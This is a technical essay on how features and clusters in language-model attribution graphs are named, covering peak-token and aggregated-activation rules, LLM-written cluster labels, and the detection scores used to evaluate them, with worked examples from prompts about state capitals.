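These cuts affect the ten of the 50 US states that have two-word names, eight of which share their first word with another state. "New" alone could stand for New Hampshire, New Jersey, New Mexico or New York. The cuts could also distort comparisons between graphs, because a feature named "Say (New)" in the graphs for both New York and New Mexico would appear unchanged even though the name referred to a different state in each.

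### Different behaviour under the same name

The opposite problem occurs when features that do different things receive the same name. In the early Dallas run, feature 44686 in layer 20 peaked on "Dallas" in one probe, on "is" in another and on "Texas" in a third. Its strongest content peak was on "Texas", so it was named "Texas", with a confidence of 0.70. It joined a cluster of five "Texas" features that spanned layers 0 to 20.

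None of the five features can be just a detector for the word "Texas". All five come from the attribution graph of the seed prompt, so they were active on that prompt, which does not contain "Texas". The peak-token name correctly identifies the content word they respond to most strongly in the probes, but it leaves out what activated them on the seed prompt.

A feature that turns "Dallas" into a representation of Texas would be direct evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step, but a feature that fires on the word "Texas" and responds weakly to some other part of the seed prompt would be much less convincing. Both could end up in the same "Texas" box, and the diagram wouldn't show how much each contributed to the box's influence.

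The number of features under each name has increased. The early run divided 39 features into 13 clusters, an average of three per cluster. In their 2026 work, Birardi and Paulo divided 458 features from the Dallas graph into eight clusters, an average of about 57. Nobody is likely to check 57 features by hand, and some may be grouped only because they share a name.

A single word can also have unrelated meanings. Birardi and Paulo give the example of "Claude" in a graph about the painter Claude Monet. Many people unconnected with painting share the name, so a feature that peaks on "Claude" may represent any or all of them. Similarly, "capital" can mean a city, money or an upper-case letter. The rule merges features by the spelling of their names, without using the sentence that would show which meaning is intended.

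### When one text decides the name

The peak-token rule takes a maximum, so one probe text can outweigh all the others. Suppose a feature peaks on "Texas" with an activation of 20 in each of nine probes, and on "Dallas" with an activation of 21 in a tenth. Under this rule the feature is named "Dallas", whereas a majority vote across the probes would name it "Texas".

Adding more probes helps with this only if they include new kinds of example, such as other painters in the case of "Hopper". One unusual text has less effect on an average or a majority vote as the number of texts grows, but ordinary texts can't lower a maximum, and each new text is another chance to find an unusually high value.

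A high activation also doesn't mean that a feature is important. Birardi compared activation with influence on the answer across the features in the Dallas graph and found almost no correlation (r = 0.02). Because this compares different features, it doesn't show that a feature's own peaks are unimportant, but it also doesn't support the assumption that the strongest response is the one that matters for the prompt. The weight of a feature's edges in the graph depends on its activation in the seed prompt. For "Say (capital)", that activation is 3.6, while the name comes from an activation about 17 times as high.

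The procedure already measures every token, so a simple improvement would be to print the highest activation on any other word, including function words, beside the name. For example, "Hopper (21.4; paintings 10.1)" would suggest that the feature may be broader than its name. In the early Dallas run, the "Dallas" cluster reached 21.47 on "Dallas" and 20.13 on "is", only 6% lower. Since "is" comes directly before "Dallas" in the relevant probe, a researcher who saw both numbers would have good reason to check whether every feature in the cluster detects the city or whether one helps to predict it.

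## Naming by aggregated activation

The peak token is a poor guide to a feature that is active across a whole phrase. Birardi's procedure puts a feature in the relationship role only if its average activation in a typical probe, counting even words like "of" and "a", is more than 55% of its peak. When activation is spread this evenly, a small change in wording can move the peak to a different word. In 2025, Birardi therefore named these features by a different rule, which takes account of every occurrence of a word, not only the peaks.

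### From a vocabulary to a name

The rule for diffuse features has four steps:

1. List the tokens in the seed prompt.
2. Add the names that the procedure has already given to content features, meaning the detectors for single tokens and concepts.
3. For each word on this list, combine the feature's activations on that word across all the probes.
4. Take the word with the highest result, skipping blacklisted words, and name the feature "(word) related".

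For the Dallas prompt, the seed contributes the candidates "capital", "state", "containing" and "Dallas". "Texas" doesn't occur in the seed, so it is a candidate only because some content features already have that name. The same is true of "seat", which comes from the probe about the seat of government.

In Birardi's early run on this prompt, four features received names of this kind, all in layer 1. Feature 52044 peaked on "USA", "capital" and "state" in different probes, but its aggregated activation was highest on "containing", so it was named "(containing) related". Feature 72774 peaked on "city", "state" and "primary" but was named "(capital) related". A feature may not be named after the words on which it most often peaks, either because they are not in the vocabulary, as is probably the case for "USA" and "primary", or because they score lower when all their occurrences count.

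Unlike the peak-token rule, this one gives full credit for a strong response on a word that isn't the peak of its probe.

The vocabulary also makes one feature's name depend on the names of others. If the procedure had named all the Texas features "Dallas", the vocabulary would not contain "Texas", and no diffuse feature could be named "(Texas) related" however strongly it responded to the word. An early naming mistake can therefore lead the procedure to misname other features that it measured correctly.

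The winning word often has only a small lead. These are the three highest values for the two features:

| Feature | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72774, "(capital) related" | "capital", 101.81 | "containing", 97.75 | "seat", 92.93 |
| 52044, "(containing) related" | "containing", 125.94 | "capital", 118.34 | "state", 110.75 |

The same two words top both features' lists, in opposite order. The second-ranked word reaches 96% of the top-ranked word's value for the first feature and 94% for the second feature. These small differences were enough to put the two features in separate clusters. A reader of the diagram would see one box about capitals and another about containment, with no indication that their members respond to nearly the same words.

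### What "aggregated" means

Suppose that a word w occurs n(w) times in the texts. The feature's activations on those occurrences can be combined in at least three ways:

- Sum: S(w) = the total of the n(w) activations
- Mean: M(w) = S(w) / n(w)
- Maximum: the largest of the n(w) activations

Birardi's description of the rule doesn't specify which of these he used, but the values for feature 52044 suggest means or maxima rather than sums. In the five Dallas probes, "state" occurs four times and "containing" once. If the values are sums, the feature averaged about 28 on each "state" and reached 126 on "containing", a very sharp response for a feature that the procedure classified as diffuse. If they are means or maxima, the feature responded about equally to all three words, as one would expect. Feature 72774 shows the same pattern, since "containing" and "seat" each occur once but score almost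 as high as "capital", which occurs twice.

The numbers therefore look more like means or maxima than sums, but they aren't enough to tell which of the two was used. Birardi's shorter description of the rule refers to the word with the maximum activation. If the procedure does use the maximum, an aggregated-activation name is a peak name chosen from a restricted list of words.

The later wording suggests the same thing. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, name relationship features after the "highest-activation semantic token", where "semantic" means a content word. They don't mention a vocabulary or combining activations at this step. Taken literally, this is the same rule they use for content features, except that the resulting name includes the word "related".

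This matters to anyone who uses these names, because the three calculations can give different names to the same feature.

### One feature, three possible names

Birardi and Paulo show the activations of feature 66851, in layer 7, on a prompt whose answer is Dover, the capital of Delaware. The feature has the name "(Capital) related". The leading word depends on how one combines the activations and on which texts one includes:

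| Calculation | Texts | Leading word | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Seed prompt and probes | "capital" | 55.2 |
| Sum | First four probes | "city" | 122.4 |
| Sum | Seed prompt and first four probes | "capital" | 128.6 |
| Mean | First four probes, with or without the seed prompt | "Dover" | 43.0 |

Summed over four probes, the feature's activation is 122.4 on "city", 120.4 on "Delaware" and 73.4 on "capital". Adding the seed prompt raises "capital" by 55.2 and leaves the other two unchanged, because neither word occurs in that prompt. The feature's highest activation is also 55.2, so the peak that supports the published name comes from the seed prompt, not from any of the probes written to test it.

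When the seed prompt is included in the sum, "capital" leads "city" by 6.2, but this lead is also fragile. In the Dallas set, the fifth probe contains "city" once and doesn't contain "capital". If the fifth Delaware probe has the same wording, an activation above 6.2 on "city" would put it back in first place.

The name also depends on which words are allowed. "City", "Delaware" and "Dover" are not in the seed prompt, so under the 2025 rule each counts only if a content feature in the same graph already has that name. If "Delaware" qualifies and "city" doesn't, the sum over four probes favours "(Delaware) related". If neither qualifies, "capital" moves ahead of both. The published name is therefore consistent with more than one version of the rule.

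Each candidate name is plausible, because the feature could respond to capitals, to cities in general or to anything connected with Delaware. The probes mix all three in the same few sentences, so choosing between sum, mean and maximum can't determine which one it responds to. The single word in the diagram makes the answer look more certain than it is.

### Why sums favour frequent words and means favour rare ones

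Since S(w) = n(w) × M(w), a word can have a large sum because its activations are high or because it occurs often. If a feature activates half as strongly on "city" as on "Dover", "city" still has the larger sum if it occurs three times as often. This bias toward frequent words is strongest for diffuse features, because they have some activation on almost every token, so each further occurrence of a word adds to its total.

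The number of occurrences depends on whoever wrote the probes. The Dallas probe about the seat of government uses "city" near the beginning and ends with "is the capital city". If the Delaware version does the same, cutting the last word would remove one "city" from the total without changing the sentence's meaning. If the activation on that word were above 2.0, the cut would put "Delaware" ahead of "city".

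Counts also depend on which spellings one treats as the same word. "States" in "United States" is a different token from "state", and capitalizing a word's first letter usually changes the token too. If these forms are counted separately, a sum splits the word's score between them, whereas a maximum is affected only in which spelling it selects.

The mean removes the effect of frequency but is unreliable for rare words. If activations on a word typically vary by about 10 between sentences, the mean of four independent occurrences varies by about 5, because the variation falls with the square root of the count, while the mean for a word seen once varies by the full 10. A list of rare words is therefore likely to include one with an unusually high mean, and the rule will select it.

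Apart from chance, "Dover" also has an advantage because of its position. If the Delaware probe is worded like the one for Austin, "Dover" comes at the end, after "capital", "city" and "Delaware". A feature for state capitals in general might activate strongly there because the context is complete, not because the word is "Dover". "Containing" similarly comes at the end of the Dallas probe about cities and states, so the name of feature 52044 may also be partly due to the word's position.

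### Correcting for frequency

An obvious correction is to ask whether a word receives more of the feature's activation than its frequency would predict. Let N be the number of tokens in the texts, T the feature's total activation on them and m = T/N its average activation per token. The word's share of the activation is S(w)/T, and its share of the tokens is n(w)/N. Dividing the first by the second gives:

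(S(w)/T) / (n(w)/N) = M(w)/m

Since m is the same for every word, this ratio ranks the words in the same order as the mean, and "Dover" would still come first. Taking the logarithm makes the ratio resemble the measures of association used in information theory, but doesn't change the order. A useful correction must also account for the amount of evidence.

One way to do this is to pull the mean of each word towards the feature's overall average, and to pull harder when the word is rare:

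adjusted mean = (S(w) + k × m) / (n(w) + k)

This equals the word's mean activation after adding k imaginary occurrences, each with the overall average activation. With k = 2, a word seen once gets two thirds of its score from the overall average, and a word seen twenty times gets about 9%.

Another option is to multiply the logarithm of the ratio by the word's total activation, which gives S(w) × ln(M(w)/m). Apart from a constant factor, this is the word's contribution to a form of mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A word scores highly only if its mean activation is above average and it accounts for a large part of the total activation.

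The example below applies both corrections to feature 66851, using the seed prompt and the first four probes. It assumes that the Delaware probes repeat the wording of the Dallas ones, which determines the number of occurrences, and it uses an invented overall average of 25.

| Word | Occurrences | Sum | Mean | Adjusted mean (k = 2) | Weighted logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 3 | 128.6 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 69.4 |
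| "Delaware" | 3 | 120.4 | 40.1 | 34.1 | 57.0 |
| "city" | 4 | 122.4 | 30.6 | 28.7 | 24.7 |
| "Dover" | 1 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 31.0 | 23.3 |

Under these assumptions, "Dover" has the highest plain mean, by only 0.1. Both corrections put "capital" first and move "city" and "Dover" well down the list. The invented average has little effect on this result, because with k = 2 "capital" has the highest adjusted mean for any overall average below about 42.7, and a feature's average over all tokens is unlikely to be as high as its average on its best word.

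But without the seed prompt, both corrections give the name "Delaware". They can adjust for differences in word frequency, but not for measuring the feature on the wrong texts or on too few. Because each word occurs only one to four times, the first decimal place of these scores is unreliable.

One could also divide a feature's sum for "city" by the average sum for "city" across all features in the graph. The sums all come from the same text, so the word's frequency cancels out. This also lowers the score of words to which most features respond, for example because of their position in the sentence. But the result depends on the comparison set, and the features in an attribution graph are a biased sample because they were all active on the seed prompt and influenced its answer.

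It would be simpler to write balanced probes, in which every candidate word occurs equally often. Then n(w) is constant, and the same word has the highest sum and the highest mean. A researcher could also put each candidate early in some sentences and late in others to reduce the effect of position. This requires more than the usual five sentences, but running a few more short probes takes little effort compared with reading the graph by hand.

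### Combining several features into one name

Birardi's procedure names features before grouping them, so it never requires a single name for features that would be named differently. If someone forms the cluster first, for example by looking at edges, they have to name it using activations combined across features as well as across texts.

Take an invented cluster of three features, with each feature's aggregated activation on two words:

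| Feature | "Texas" | "capital" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 20 |
| C | 3 | 18 |
| Sum | 65 | 43 |

"Texas" has the highest single value, 60, and the highest sum, 65 compared with 43 for "capital". But a majority vote selects "capital", because it is the leading word for two of the three features. "Capital" also has the higher sum if each feature's values are first divided by that feature's maximum: 0.08 + 1 + 1 = 2.08, compared with 1 + 0.10 + 0.17 = 1.27 for "Texas".

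The two answers differ because feature A has larger activations than the others, and it isn't obvious that larger activations should count for more. Part of a feature's scale is arbitrary. Tripling all of a feature's activations and dividing its output weights in the dictionary by three would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Feature A's 60 might therefore represent no more activity in the model than feature B's 20.

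Multiplying each activation by the length of the feature's vector of output weights removes this ambiguity, because the product is the size of the feature's contribution to the reconstruction. If "Texas" still ranks first, feature A makes the larger contribution, and there is a better case for letting it dominate.

Dividing by each feature's own maximum gives every feature about the same weight, even those that barely respond to the probes. If B and C had maxima of 0.20 and 0.18 instead of 20 and 18, their scaled values could be the same, and they would still outweigh feature A. A majority vote has this problem too, and it also ignores how close a feature's top activations are, so a feature with 20 on "capital" and 19 on "Texas" counts as a full vote for "capital".

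For a diagram of a single prompt, weighting each feature by its influence on the answer may make more sense. The name "Texas" explains more of what the box does on that prompt if feature A accounts for most of the cluster's influence, and "capital" explains more if B and C do. Neither name would describe all three features well, and a name chosen by influence could change with the prompt.

The disagreement is a reason to look at the cluster again. In this example, "Texas" fits one feature and "capital" fits two, so neither name describes a property that all three share. Birardi's procedure would have given A a different name from B and C, and so separated it from them. Splitting the cluster is often better than finding a cleverer way to average it, unless the edges give a good reason to keep the features together.

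Large clusters make the problem harder to see. Clusters in the Dallas graph of Birardi and Paulo average 57 features. In a cluster of that size, a word could win a majority vote by 29 to 28, and the box would look the same as if all 57 features had given that word. Printing the count beside the name, as in "capital (29 of 57)", would show the difference.

### How little "related" rules out

The word "related" makes a name easy to satisfy. A feature named "capital" should respond to that word, so an equally strong response to "city" or "seat" counts against the name. The same response would support the name "(capital) related", because cities and seats of government are related to capitals. Only a response to text that has nothing to do with capitals would clearly count against it.

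Birardi's probes don't include such texts. All five Dallas probes are about cities, states and capitals, so almost all their content words are related to one another. A feature that fires only in passages about government would look diffuse on these probes, and so would one that fires on nearly all English text. The procedure would name both "(something) related", and the missing word would depend on small differences between words on the same subject. The four diffuse features in the early run were active on all five probes, so they could be of either kind.

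Running the same features on a few sentences about cooking or football would distinguish these cases. If the activation stays about as high, the feature probably has no special connection with capitals or Texas. Running this test before naming takes little extra work, since the procedure already records activations on any text.

Like the "Say" names, the names of diffuse features can change with the probes. In Birardi's early comparison of the Dallas and Oakland graphs, "(Texas) related" became "(California) related". "US states" would be a better description, but the rule can only use a single word from its list.

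Some of these names are almost meaningless because they are restricted to single tokens. The same comparison contains a cluster called "(United) related", which a reader who sees only the diagram could take to be about an airline, a football club or unity.

The names also don't specify a relation, although the role is called "relationship". Birardi and Paulo suggest that these features represent a relation or a context rather than a particular entity. A relation connects two things, as in "is the capital of" or "is located in". "(Capital) related" could refer to either, or just to the general subject. For feature 52044, Birardi suggests that "(containing) related" may indicate a feature for spatial containment. But its three strongest words are "containing", "capital" and "state", which are also the main words in the seed prompt apart from "Dallas". A feature for the whole topic of states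 and their capitals would fit those values equally well.

Even the 2026 paper is inconsistent about the names of these boxes. In the text, Birardi and Paulo list the eight clusters in the Dallas graph, including one called "state". The caption of their diagram gives the same names, except that it has "(capital) related" instead of "state". This may be a slip, or the two names may refer to the same features. A reader can't tell which from the names, because a group of features that responds to "state" could also reasonably be called "capital-related".

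Patel and colleagues took the opposite approach when they instructed a language model to group features. They told the model to prefer specific labels, especially proper nouns that recur in the feature descriptions, over broad categories, and to leave features ungrouped if they had only a weak connection to the prompt or the output. Many diffuse features might therefore receive no name, which is reasonable if the evidence doesn't support one.

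Specific names are easier to prove wrong, but this doesn't make them more likely to be right. For a feature that responds to both Texas and California, a preference for proper nouns would favour "Texas", which is too narrow, over "US states". The name "(Texas) related" is vague enough to cover California too, but it still misleads by drawing the reader's attention only to Texas.

As with peak-token names, printing the runners-up would help. For feature 52044, "containing 126, capital 118, state 111" is only slightly longer than "(containing) related", and it shows how similar the feature is to the one called "(capital) related". The label should also specify whether the numbers are sums, means or maxima, since that choice can change the order of the words.

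## Names written by a language model for a whole cluster

Unlike a token rule, a language model can name a cluster "US states", because it writes a name in its own words from evidence about the members. The name depends on the evidence and instructions the language model receives, and on what it learned about the subject in training.

### From five texts to a name

Patel and colleagues tested a deliberately simple version on graphs for Gemma-2-2B. They used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to describe, group and name the features. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature separately. It receives five passages where the feature fires strongly, with the key tokens marked, and the output tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then writes a label of one to five words and a short elaboration.

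Two features in the Dallas graph show the advantage of names written by a language model over a token rule. One fires on the names of states and promotes forms of the word "governor", so GPT-5 mini labelled it "say 'governor'". A peak-token rule would probably have named it after a state. The other fires on "capital" in passages about loans and markets, and GPT-5 mini labelled it "capital (economics)", which distinguishes it from the features for capital cities.

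Next, GPT-5 mini reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named clusters, leaving out any that have little to do with the prompt. It then goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly adding them to existing clusters. A last pass merges, renames or drops clusters. This costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585.

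Under the instructions, GPT-5 mini must keep "Texas", "say Texas" and "suppress Texas" in separate clusters. This should help with features like the one Lindsey and colleagues found that suppresses "Austin". But GPT-5 mini must also treat the passages as its main evidence and use the output tokens only when they form a clear pattern. If the list of suppressed tokens is noisy, such a feature could still be labelled "say Austin".

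GPT-5 mini isn't given a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its edges. It therefore can't distinguish a "Texas" feature that is active on "Dallas" from one that is active on "is", although the two may have different roles in the graph. It is given the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, and anyone who reads "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "Austin" can guess that there should be a "Texas" cluster. The instructions forbid taking names from the prompt, but Patel and colleagues don't report a run in which they hid the prompt.

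### Two detection scores

To compare these clusters with human ones, Patel and colleagues used the 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand. They scored each cluster in two ways:

- Feature detection: a language model reads a description of the cluster and ten feature descriptions, and picks the one that belongs to the cluster. Guessing gives 10%.
- Text detection: it reads the same cluster description and ten passages, and picks the five that activate features in the cluster. Guessing gives 50%.

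| Clusters | Features per cluster | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 200 features | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |

Both kinds of cluster do far better than random ones, so their members share something that a short description can express. GPT-5 mini has a clear lead in feature detection but no lead in text detection.

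The difference in feature-detection scores probably comes from how the clusters were made. GPT-5 mini groups features with similar descriptions, and feature detection tests whether their descriptions match. Human annotators also group features by their edges or by their role on the prompt, as with "Michael Jordan" and "synergy", which lowers their scores on this test. Text detection uses the passages themselves, and on that test the human and GPT-5 mini clusters do equally well.

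For every cluster, whether human or automatic, a language model wrote a new description from the descriptions of its members. Both scores test that description, not the name that appears in the diagrams. If an annotator had called a cluster of Texas features "Oklahoma", the scores would have been the same, so the results support the grouping more than the naming.

The 15 graphs are also less varied than their number suggests. Three of the prompts are about Michael Jordan's sport, in English, French and Spanish, and another three are analogies that begin with Mexico.

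### What makes the tests easy

GPT-5 mini wrote the feature descriptions, formed its clusters from them, wrote the cluster descriptions and then judged the matches. Patel and colleagues checked the judging by repeating it with two models from other companies. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, feature detection was 65.7% for human clusters and 93.3% for the automatic ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 58.3% and 84.9%. In text detection, the human clusters scored higher with both of these judges, by about one point or less.

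So the result doesn't depend on GPT-5 mini scoring its own output too highly. But using a different judge doesn't correct mistakes in the descriptions. If GPT-5 mini wrongly describes five features as being about Texas, it will group them, and any competent judge will rate their descriptions as matching.

Such mistakes may be fairly common. In a separate test, a language model given the evidence for one feature picked the correct description from ten options 79.9% of the time. Some of the failures may be harmless, since a graph often contains several features with almost the same description, but the grouping step uses only these descriptions and has no access to the passages.

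The two detection tests also take their wrong answers from features in the same graph that belong to no cluster. GPT-5 mini leaves out features that seem weak, noisy or purely grammatical, so a judge may only have to distinguish "Texas" from punctuation. It doesn't have to distinguish "Texas" from "Oklahoma" if both have clusters, although a wrong name would do the most harm in such cases.

This may explain the highest score in the table. When GPT-5 mini sees only the top 200 features, other features about Texas can remain ungrouped and appear among the wrong answers. If it sees all the features, it can add these to the "Texas" cluster, which makes the remaining wrong answers easier to rule out. Feature detection rises from 81.9% with the top 200 features to 93.4% with all of them, while text detection rises by only 1.5 points. Human annotators grouped an average of 34 features per graph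 and left hundreds ungrouped, so their clusters may have been tested against harder wrong answers than those in the full run.

The feature-detection test was not held out. Its correct answer is one of the descriptions that the language model had just summarised, which may partly explain why random clusters score 22.1% instead of 10%. For text detection, the paper doesn't specify whether the test passages differ from the five used to describe each feature. Both sets come from passages that strongly activate the features, so they could overlap. Separating them would be easy and would show whether a description applies to text the language model hadn't already seen.

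### Finding the missing state

A test on questions about capitals comes closer to testing the names. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and looked for a cluster named after the state or country that the prompt leaves out. They found such a cluster for 97 of the 100 prompts. For two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features but GPT-5 mini hadn't grouped them. For the third, the graph contained no suitable features.

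This is a good result for a method that costs about five cents a graph, but the missing name is also easiest to guess on these prompts. One could test for guessing by giving GPT-5 mini the feature descriptions from the Dallas graph with the prompt about Los Angeles. If it reported a "California" cluster, it would be getting the name from the prompt.

The researchers also changed these clusters' activations. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, both on prompts that Gemma-2-2B had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. The features to which GPT-5 mini gave the expected name therefore did affect the answer.

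The name also depends on the units being clustered. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the model's neurons instead of dictionary features, GPT-5 mini grouped only 21.6% of them, compared with 60.2% of the features. For the prompt about Burlington, whose answer is Montpelier, the features gave a "Vermont" cluster but the neurons did not. Information about Vermont may still be spread over many neurons, none of which has a clear description of its own.

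The method can also produce names that nobody was looking for. A stronger language model rated how interesting the annotated graphs were for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia sentences. Patel and colleagues reviewed the ten most promising graphs by hand and considered two of them interesting. One was for a sentence about a highway that leaves a city and follows "the North". Gemma-2-2B continued it with "Fork", and with more text wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The graph had clusters about rivers, although the unfinished sentence doesn't mention water. The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead, but "North Fork" is such a common name for a river that the features may only reflect that association.

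### Coherent clusters with useless names

Arithmetic gave much worse results. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that a language model can add two numbers along parallel paths, one that works out the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their procedure on about 200 additions and got clusters such as "plus sign", "year digits" and "digits and currency".

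A language model then sorted all 1,885 cluster names by type. It classified 65% as names for tokens in the prompt, such as particular digits, and 29% as names for outputting a number. Only 12 names, less than 1%, described a step in the calculation. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the clusters scored 87% in feature detection and 70% in text detection.

A name can therefore be easy to match to its cluster without explaining anything about how the model reached the answer. Patel and colleagues likewise conclude that the scores measure whether a cluster is coherent.

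The choice of texts probably contributes to the problem. The five passages for each feature come from a general corpus, where most numbers are years, prices and dates. A feature that helps with sums ending in 2 may fire most strongly on years ending in 2, and "year digits" then reasonably describes the passages.

### Clustering by what a neuron reads and promotes

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a different order and different evidence. They first cluster neurons by their effects on a set of related prompts, then ask a language model to describe each cluster. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

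They give each neuron an attribution profile, which has two parts for every prompt. If m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the model's internal vector for input token i and yⱼ is the score of possible output token j, then:

- input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ
- output contribution to token j = m × ∂yⱼ/∂m

The first estimates how much of the activation comes from each word in the prompt, and the second estimates how much the neuron adds to each of the top five outputs. The peak token shows only where a neuron fires. A neuron may fire on the final "Answer:" because "Dallas" came earlier, and the input attribution would show this. In tests on ordinary web text, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

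To compare two neurons, Arora and colleagues calculate a, the similarity of their input attributions, and b, the similarity of their output contributions. They set negative values to zero and combine the two as 2ab/(a + b), which is high only if both are high. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. They average this score over the prompts on which both neurons appear, choose the number of clusters by hand, and group the neurons with a standard clustering algorithm.

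This keeps a neuron that promotes "Austin" apart from one that suppresses it, even if both respond to "Dallas". With 64 clusters on the questions about capitals, almost no pairs of neurons within a cluster had opposite effects on every output, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs for simpler clustering methods. But the clusters were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how much closer neurons are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

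### How the descriptions are written and scored

For each cluster, Arora and colleagues average the profiles of its members. One language model writes several descriptions of what the cluster reads, and another writes several of what it promotes. In separate runs, a language model tries to predict the original numbers from each description. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 then turns the best description of each kind into a single label of one to three words.

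The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's for eight clusters that people had made for the Dallas prompt. For inputs, the average scores were almost the same, 0.779 for the expert and 0.774 for the language model. For outputs, the language model scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. But the language model had 20 attempts per cluster, of which only the best counted, and its descriptions were scored on the same prompts it had used to write them. Its lead on outputs is probably too large to come from these advantages alone, but a fairer test would select the description on one set of prompts and score it on another.

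The scores again apply to the descriptions, not to the short labels, and a label can differ a lot from its description. In the full run, the description of what one cluster reads lists "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach" beside "Dallas" as examples of locations. The label is simply "Texas Dallas", so a reader can't tell from it how confused the evidence was.

Some labels also seem to change between runs. Two tables in the paper's appendix list clusters under the same numbers but with different labels. Cluster 44 is "Dallas Texas" in one and "Texas Dallas" in the other, so the tables appear to describe the same clusters. But cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in the first and "state tokens" in the second, and cluster 51 is "not[Warwick geography]" in one and "not[factual answers]" in the other, where "not" marks a cluster that suppresses something. A reader would draw different conclusions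 from the two versions. Labelling every cluster several times and printing the alternatives would reveal these changes and take little extra work.

### When a label and its effect disagree

Arora and colleagues also switched off each cluster to see how the output changed. On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, this fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without "capital city first token", the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%, as if it had identified the state without going on to its capital. Both results fit the labels well. Switching off most of the other clusters had little effect.

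A specific label can be misleading. In Qwen3 32B, a larger model from Alibaba, one cluster is labelled "Sacramento S-capitals", but switching it off on the Dallas prompt reduced "Austin" to 1.0%. Arora and colleagues describe it as a broad cluster for capitals. They had asked for labels as specific as possible.

In a more practical test, they studied a prompt in which a hurried user asks which of five leftover pills to take. Llama gave unsafe advice in 28% of its replies. The researchers formed 20 clusters from about 150 variants of the prompt, and then removed or doubled each cluster on the original:

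| Label | Unsafe when removed | Unsafe when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | 12% | 90% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "safety refusal trigger" | 28% | 66% |

The first label fits, since removing a cluster that redirects the model to safety should make its advice worse. The second refers to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint, and that cluster's strong effect was a useful discovery. But the last two labels suggest the opposite of what happened. Removing the "medication safety deflection" cluster ended the unsafe advice, and doubling the "safety refusal trigger" cluster more than doubled the unsafe advice, though it also made 24% of the replies incoherent.

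One possible reason is that the descriptions cover only the first token of the reply, while the test judged the whole reply. A cluster may promote a cautious opening word without making the rest of the answer safe.

The method's names for arithmetic were much more informative than those of Patel and colleagues. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 and obtained labels such as "sums near 42" and "correct even operand sums" for 18 + 24. The two studies used different models and units, but the names probably differed mainly because of the evidence given to the language model. Data on a cluster's behavior across thousands of sums can reveal a pattern that five passages about years and prices would not.

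Even so, the label "sums near 42" leaves out that the cluster is also active for sums near 140. Removing or doubling any one cluster for 18 + 24 never changed the model's answer, so the experiment couldn't confirm that these labels describe necessary steps.

### One feature with several meanings

Both methods assume that a single description can cover each unit or cluster. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested this for individual features, including those of Gemma-2-2B. Its method, CircuitLens, takes 100 texts from across a feature's range of activation and records which earlier features and attention heads made the feature fire on each one. It groups the texts where the feature fired for similar causes. A language model describes each group and then combines the descriptions.

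Features in layer 0 averaged 1.05 groups, so one meaning was usually enough. The average was 4.5 in layer 7 and just under 3 in layers 12 and 21. Some of these divisions may be too fine. For one feature in layer 12, the groups looked unrelated at first, but in all of them the feature fired on things the text had already mentioned.

If the count for layer 7 is roughly right, five strongly activating passages may show only one or two of a feature's meanings. A cluster of five such features could respond to about twenty kinds of text, and its name would cover only the kinds that happened to be in the sample. Drawing passages from the whole range of activation, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues do, would make the name less likely to miss some of them.

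Their other method, WeightLens, needs neither a corpus nor a language model. It uses the model's weights to find tokens that should activate a feature, and keeps those that do so without any context. It found such tokens for 32.7% of Gemma-2-2B's features, mostly outside the middle layers. For these features, the method offers a quick check on a name. If "Texas" alone doesn't activate a member of the "Texas" cluster but another word does, the name may be wrong for that member. The remaining two thirds of features depend on context, and descriptions based on activating texts were also worse for these features.

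## What agreement with the top activations shows

A common way to check a feature's name is to read the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and see whether they fit the name. Birardi did this for feature 12928 in layer 1, which his aggregation rule had named "(texas) related". Neuronpedia's automatic label for the same feature was "AssemblyCulture", the name of a setting in Microsoft's .NET software. Among the feature's top activations on Neuronpedia, Birardi found an official Texas government document that contains both "Texas" and "Austin". He took this as validating his name over the automatic one.

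### One document about Texas

The document is evidence for the name because nobody wrote it to test the feature, so the feature's response to texts about Texas isn't limited to the five probes. But it shows only that at least one of the texts that strongly activate the feature is about Texas. The feature may be responding to other parts of the official document, such as its headings, dates, section numbers or legal phrases.

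The feature's behaviour on the probes makes this a real possibility. Its aggregated activation was 101 on "Texas", but also 91 on "Dallas", 91 on "state" and 75 on "capital". Within individual probes, it peaked on "entity", "attribute" and "relationship", the labels before the colon at the start of each sentence. The naming rule chooses from a list of words that excludes these labels, so the name doesn't reflect them.

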